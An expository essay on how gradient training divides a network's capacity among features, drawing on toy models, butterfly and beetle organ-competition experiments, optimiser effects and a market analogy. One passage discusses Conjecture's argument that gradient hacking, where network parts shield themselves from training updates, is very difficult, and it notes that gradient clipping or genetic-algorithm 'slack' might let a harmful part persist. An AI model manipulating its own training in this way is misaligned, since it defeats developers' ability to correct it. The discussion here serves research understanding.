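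A feature's growth depends on its vector's length as well as its usefulness, because a long vector changes faster than a short one with the same marginal loss reduction. But length affects only the speed of the change. The sign of the marginal loss reduction determines whether the vector grows or shrinks.

The sum would have the same form if we grouped the weights by neuron or did not group them at all. So although it shows that features have no independent fitness under gradient flow, it gives no reason to regard them as the natural parts of a network.

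### How training assigns credit

Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for every weight. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post by the AI company Conjecture, argues from this property that no part of a network can shield itself from updates as long as a differentiable path connects it to the loss, because training adjusts the part's inner weights, inputs and outputs all at once. The evidence is mostly this reasoning, together with the author's failed attempts to build a small counterexample by hand.

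Genetic algorithms assign credit more coarsely. They make random changes to whole candidate networks and compare only the total losses, so a harmful change can survive alongside a more useful one, as feature C did by hitchhiking with A. Conjecture calls this room for harmful changes "slack" and expects parts that work against the whole to appear more readily under genetic algorithms.

Redundancy also works differently under the two procedures. Suppose a network contains two copies of a module, with settings a and b, and its output is badly wrong whenever the copies disagree. A simple loss of this kind is

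L = (1 − (a + b)/2)² + 100(a − b)²

Both settings start at 0, where the loss is 1, and the best value for both is 1. A mutation that changes only a to 0.1 raises the loss to about 1.9, so a genetic algorithm rejects it. To be accepted, a mutation would have to change both copies in the same way, which rarely happens by chance. Duplication therefore protects the module against mutation.

Penalizing disagreement between a and b gives no protection against gradient descent. When the two settings are equal, the penalty has a slope of zero and the rest of the loss has the same slope for both, so gradient descent moves them together. At a = b = 0.1, the loss has already fallen to 0.81.

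### Competition between growing organs

Insects are a biological example of parts that compete but do not reproduce separately. A caterpillar carries imaginal discs, small pouches of tissue that later become the wings, legs and other structures of the adult. Nijhout and Wheeler (1996) explain in *Growth models of complex allometries in holometabolous insects* that these structures do most of their growing after the insect has stopped eating. They have to share the nutrients it stored as a larva.

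Nijhout and Emlen (1998), in *Competition among body parts in the development and evolution of insect morphology*, tested whether insect body parts affect one another's size. They removed the hindwing discs from buckeye butterfly caterpillars, and the adults emerged with unusually heavy forewings. They also treated beetles with a hormone that produced males with short horns or none. Those males had larger eyes than untreated males of the same size. The hormone did not enlarge the eyes of females, which have no horns, so the males' larger eyes probably came from the loss of the horns rather than the hormone.

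The trade-off in beetles was also heritable. Nijhout and Emlen found a negative genetic correlation between horn size and eye size, so selection for longer horns tends to produce smaller eyes.

Klingenberg and Nijhout measured the effect in butterflies more closely in a follow-up experiment, reported in *Competition among growing organs and developmental control of morphological asymmetry* (1998). They removed one hindwing disc from some caterpillars and both from others, and injured a control group without touching the wing discs. The weights below are for a single wing or leg, adjusted for body size.

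| Hindwing discs removed | Forewing | Hindleg | Midleg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 mg | 0.365 mg | 0.400 mg |
| One | 2.59 mg | 0.375 mg | 0.411 mg |
| Both | 2.77 mg | 0.406 mg | 0.428 mg |

When the researchers removed one disc, the forewing on that side grew about 5% heavier than the other forewing. Removing both discs produced no such difference, and surgery without removal produced no difference in the direction that competition predicts. The effect on symmetry was weaker in the hindlegs and too small to detect in the midlegs, which grow farthest from the missing disc.

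The pattern fits competition for something carried in the insect's blood, which mixes slowly between the two sides. Klingenberg and Nijhout think it could be a nutrient or a growth factor. They consider oxygen unlikely because the main air tubes run separately along each side, so competition for oxygen would have affected almost only one side. The experiments do not identify the substance. Growing discs might instead release something that inhibits their neighbours.

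Features can compete for capacity without being units of selection, because competition for a limited resource does not require independent fitness. For example, removing one of a butterfly's wings lets another grow heavier, just as deleting feature A's vector lets feature B's recover. The butterfly passes on its genes through its eggs or sperm, so a forewing that grows at a hindwing's expense gains no descendants by it.

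The insects also show a gap between the third and fourth premises. Wings have no independent fitness, but no arbiter has to divide the resource between them during growth. Klingenberg and Nijhout point out that their explanation requires only a limiting resource, not a mechanism for the nervous system to compare organ sizes. Each disc takes up the resource that reaches it. Natural selection acts on whole butterflies and shapes how strongly the discs take up resources, but only over generations.

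The extra growth did not noticeably enlarge the forewings either. Their area was 234 square millimetres in butterflies with both hindwings and 239 in butterflies with none, a difference that chance could easily explain. The added weight therefore did not make up for the lost wing surface. In a neural network, by contrast, when a researcher deletes a feature's vector, gradient flow lengthens the remaining vectors only where this lowers the loss. The conclusion that training allocates capacity to serve one objective therefore depends on the second premise, about what the gradient measures, as well as on the absence of independent fitness.

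### Poor arrangements that persist

Even if a single objective sets every share, training can leave a worse set of features in place. Suppose feature B holds the only dimension of a ReLU toy model, while feature A, which is twice as important, starts with a tiny vector and a negative bias. As with other dropped features that have a negative bias, A's own error then produces no gradient that could lengthen its vector. B keeps the dimension, although representing A instead would halve the loss from the missing feature.

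A network can also stop improving at an arrangement in which no single feature is stuck in this way. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derived a formula for the toy model's loss and found that, with two hidden dimensions, regular polygons are critical points, where every slope of the loss is zero. Gradient flow that reaches such a point stays there, even if another arrangement has a lower loss. The polygons also affected training by stochastic gradient descent, in which networks moved from simpler, high-loss solutions to more complex, low-loss ones.

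These cases limit how strong the second premise can be. The gradient measures how a small change to a feature's vector would affect the loss, given where all the other vectors are now. It doesn't compare whole arrangements of vectors, so gradient descent can settle on a poor allocation, and the starting weights can determine which one.

A head start does not give a feature independent fitness. In the example, B keeps the dimension because A's vector receives no signal to grow, not because B grows at the network's expense. The initial weights help to explain which features the network represents, but every later change to a vector follows the slope of the total loss.

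### Steps, noise and weight decay

The sum of squares is exact only for gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps, while real training takes finite ones. *LCA* (2019), short for "Loss Change Allocation", measured how far real training departs from that ideal. The method divides each change in the loss among the parameters, according to how far each one moved and how steeply the loss sloped along the way. Barely more than half of the parameters helped lower the loss in any given iteration, and some entire layers raised it on balance over the course of training.

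On this evidence, not every part's change lowers the loss at each step of ordinary training. The argument for a single arbiter therefore depends on whether the exceptions favour some features regardless of how those features affect the loss.

Two changes that would each reduce the loss can increase it when made together if the step size is too large. Suppose two weights, a and b, start at 0 and help correct the same error, with loss (1 − a − b)². With a step size of 0.6, gradient descent moves each weight to 1.2. Either change alone would lower the loss from 1 to 0.04, but together they raise it to 1.96. With a step size of 0.06, updating both weights lowers the loss to 0.58. The increase is due to the step size, and neither weight benefits from it.

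Training usually calculates each step on a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, which adds noise. If a feature is present in one input in a thousand, about 90% of batches of 100 inputs do not contain it. On those batches the feature's only effect is the interference in its reading, so the update tends to shorten its vector or turn it away from others. Batches that do contain the feature push strongly in its favour. For any set of weights, the average gradient over all possible batches equals the gradient of the full loss, but a run of unlucky batches can still decide the outcome between features of nearly equal value.

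Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. A common setting multiplies the accumulated step by 0.9 before adding the new gradient. If the gradient on a weight has been constant for a long time and then reverses, the weight continues in the old direction for six more steps. A feature's vector can therefore keep growing briefly after its growth starts to raise the loss. *LCA* offers a similar hypothesis for the layers that moved against the gradient: training oscillates, and these layers may lag behind the rest.

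Gradient clipping, which caps unusually large gradients, fits the argument more easily. Whether it caps each weight's gradient or shrinks the whole gradient in proportion, every weight still moves in the direction that lowers the loss, but more slowly. Conjecture notes that clipping might therefore let a harmful part with very large weights survive for a long time.

Weight decay differs from these departures because it pushes in the same direction at every step. It adds −δW_i to the rate of change of each vector, where δ is its strength, and this can raise the loss. But the result is again gradient flow, on a different objective:

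L + (δ/2) Σ_i n_i

Training now balances the network's errors against the total squared length of its vectors. In the linear toy model, a feature with importance I and a dimension to itself ends up with a squared length of 1 − δ/(4I). At δ = 0.1, this is 0.975 for a feature with importance 1, 0.75 for one with importance 0.1, and zero for any feature with importance below 0.025.

A network can therefore drop a feature even when that feature could have a whole dimension to itself. Weight decay can cause this because it penalizes the length of every feature at the same rate, however many dimensions are available. The first premise has to refer to the full objective, including any such penalty, and not just to the error on the data. Even then, the premise holds only approximately for some versions of Adam, because they rescale the gradient but apply weight decay separately.

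Because of noise, lag and oversized steps, the single objective describes only the general course of training. To disprove this account, researchers would have to find a feature that grows steadily over many steps even though its growth raises the full objective, and that still does so when they repeat the run with smaller steps and larger batches.

### The same division in a market

At the best allocation, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal loss reduction from extra capacity. This shared value corresponds to the price in a competitive market, where each buyer keeps buying until another unit is worth no more than its price. The last unit is therefore worth the same to every buyer, although no one decides how much each should get.

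The comparison to a single arbiter is exact in the quadratic model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, because features affect each other's shares only through the limit on total capacity. An imaginary arbiter could therefore divide up the layer by setting one cutoff for all features and giving each feature capacity until the benefit of adding more, per unit of capacity, no longer exceeds that cutoff.

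In the earlier example of four features in two dimensions, with a kurtosis of 9, suppose the price is 2.9 per dimension. The first feature would buy a whole dimension, the second 0.78, the third 0.56 and the fourth nothing. Total demand would be 2.33 dimensions, more than the two available, so the auctioneer would raise the price. At about 4.1, demand would equal supply, and the resulting allocation would minimise the loss.

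Equal marginal values therefore cannot show that a single arbiter divided the capacity. The same problem arises in ecology, where MacArthur's animals jointly minimise a function that none of them follows.

A market and a single arbiter can produce different outcomes when one participant harms another. Buyers in an ordinary market do not pay for damage to third parties unless a rule makes them. Similarly, features A and B would share the dimension if each responded only to its own error, but gradient descent drops B because B causes error in A's reading.

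Even this comparison can't distinguish a single arbiter from a market that charges every buyer for the harm it causes, because with suitable charges independent buyers would also drop B. No final allocation can rule out such a market, so the evidence has to come from how the network reaches the allocation.

Engineers write the training procedure, so they know in full how it works. It computes the gradient for each weight from a single total loss. No feature has a budget or a measure of value separate from that loss. In a market, by contrast, buyers start with their own aims, and prices result from them.

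"Single" here refers to the objective. A network has one arbiter if all its weight updates follow from the same loss, even if engineers spread the calculation over thousands of chips and each chip updates its own weights without information about most of the others.

### Changing the objective

If the objective sets each feature's share of capacity, changing the objective should change the shares, even when the network and the data stay the same. The switch from squared error to the fourth power of the error tests this, and it led networks to learn all 100 features instead of 50. Across ten random seeds at each exponent, the unevenness of the errors varied by at most 0.003, so lucky starting weights cannot explain the change.

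The new objective did much less to determine which neurons each feature used. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained network's assignment of features to neurons with their own, and described the weights with only three numbers. Random assignments produced 1.9 times the trained network's loss. A more regular assignment that kept the overlaps between features small produced only 1.12 times the loss, about the same as the network's own assignment when its weights were also described with three numbers. The loss is much lower when overlaps are small and evenly spread, but many different assignments achieve this.

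The fourth-power experiment is strong evidence that features' shares of capacity depend on the objective, but weaker evidence that they depend on a single total. Changing the exponent also changes each feature's own error term, so the shares might change even if each feature responded only to its own error.

A more direct test would keep every error term the same and change only which vectors each one adjusts. Programmers can block part of the gradient during training so that the error in A's reading no longer adjusts B's vector, and vice versa. In the one-dimensional linear example, B should then keep a squared length of 2/3 instead of shrinking to zero. If B shrank to zero anyway, the explanation that it shrinks because this lowers the total loss would be wrong.

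### Goals outside the loss

A network can use its capacity effectively to reduce the training loss and still not do what its builders wanted. Training with squared error, for example, led the network with 50 neurons to ignore half of the functions it was meant to compute.

Training data can produce the same mismatch. Suppose a network learns to recognise cows from photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass. A feature for grass then lowers the training loss, and may therefore receive capacity that the network's designers would prefer to give to the animal's shape. The loss is still the arbiter of capacity, but on this data it favours a shortcut that fails for a cow on a beach.

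Even if the objective is a poor one, as this objection suggests, it could still be the only thing that sets the features' shares of capacity. Whether it is affects how someone could change what a network represents. If the grass feature had fitness independent of the loss, correcting the loss might not be enough to remove it. If the feature depends on the loss alone, better data or a better objective should reduce its share, although poor starting positions and flat regions of the loss can delay this.

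The argument requires an objective that stays fixed, or at least one that the features do not alter. Two networks trained against each other break this condition. In the simplest case, one network adjusts a weight a to lower the product ab, while the other adjusts a weight b to raise it. Under gradient flow, the pair of weights moves around a circle forever. Each network follows a gradient, but no single function of the weights decreases throughout.

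A network can also influence its own training data. Conjecture limits its argument to supervised and self-supervised learning on data that the model does not affect, and names reinforcement learning (training on the results of a model's own actions) as a case where outputs could steer later data. If a system recommends videos and trains on the clicks that follow, a feature that leads it to recommend more cat videos would make cats more common in the new data. In the toy model, raising a feature's activation probability from 5% to 10% nearly doubles the loss from dropping it. By making cats more common, the cat feature would increase its own marginal loss reduction.

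At each step, the feature's growth would still follow the gradient of the loss on the current data. But changes in the data would now also change the loss, and could raise it by more than training lowers it. A feature could then keep gaining capacity while the system's predictions got worse. This is closer to independent fitness than anything in the toy models, where the experimenter fixes the activation probabilities in advance. Training the same system on a fixed record of past clicks would remove the effect.
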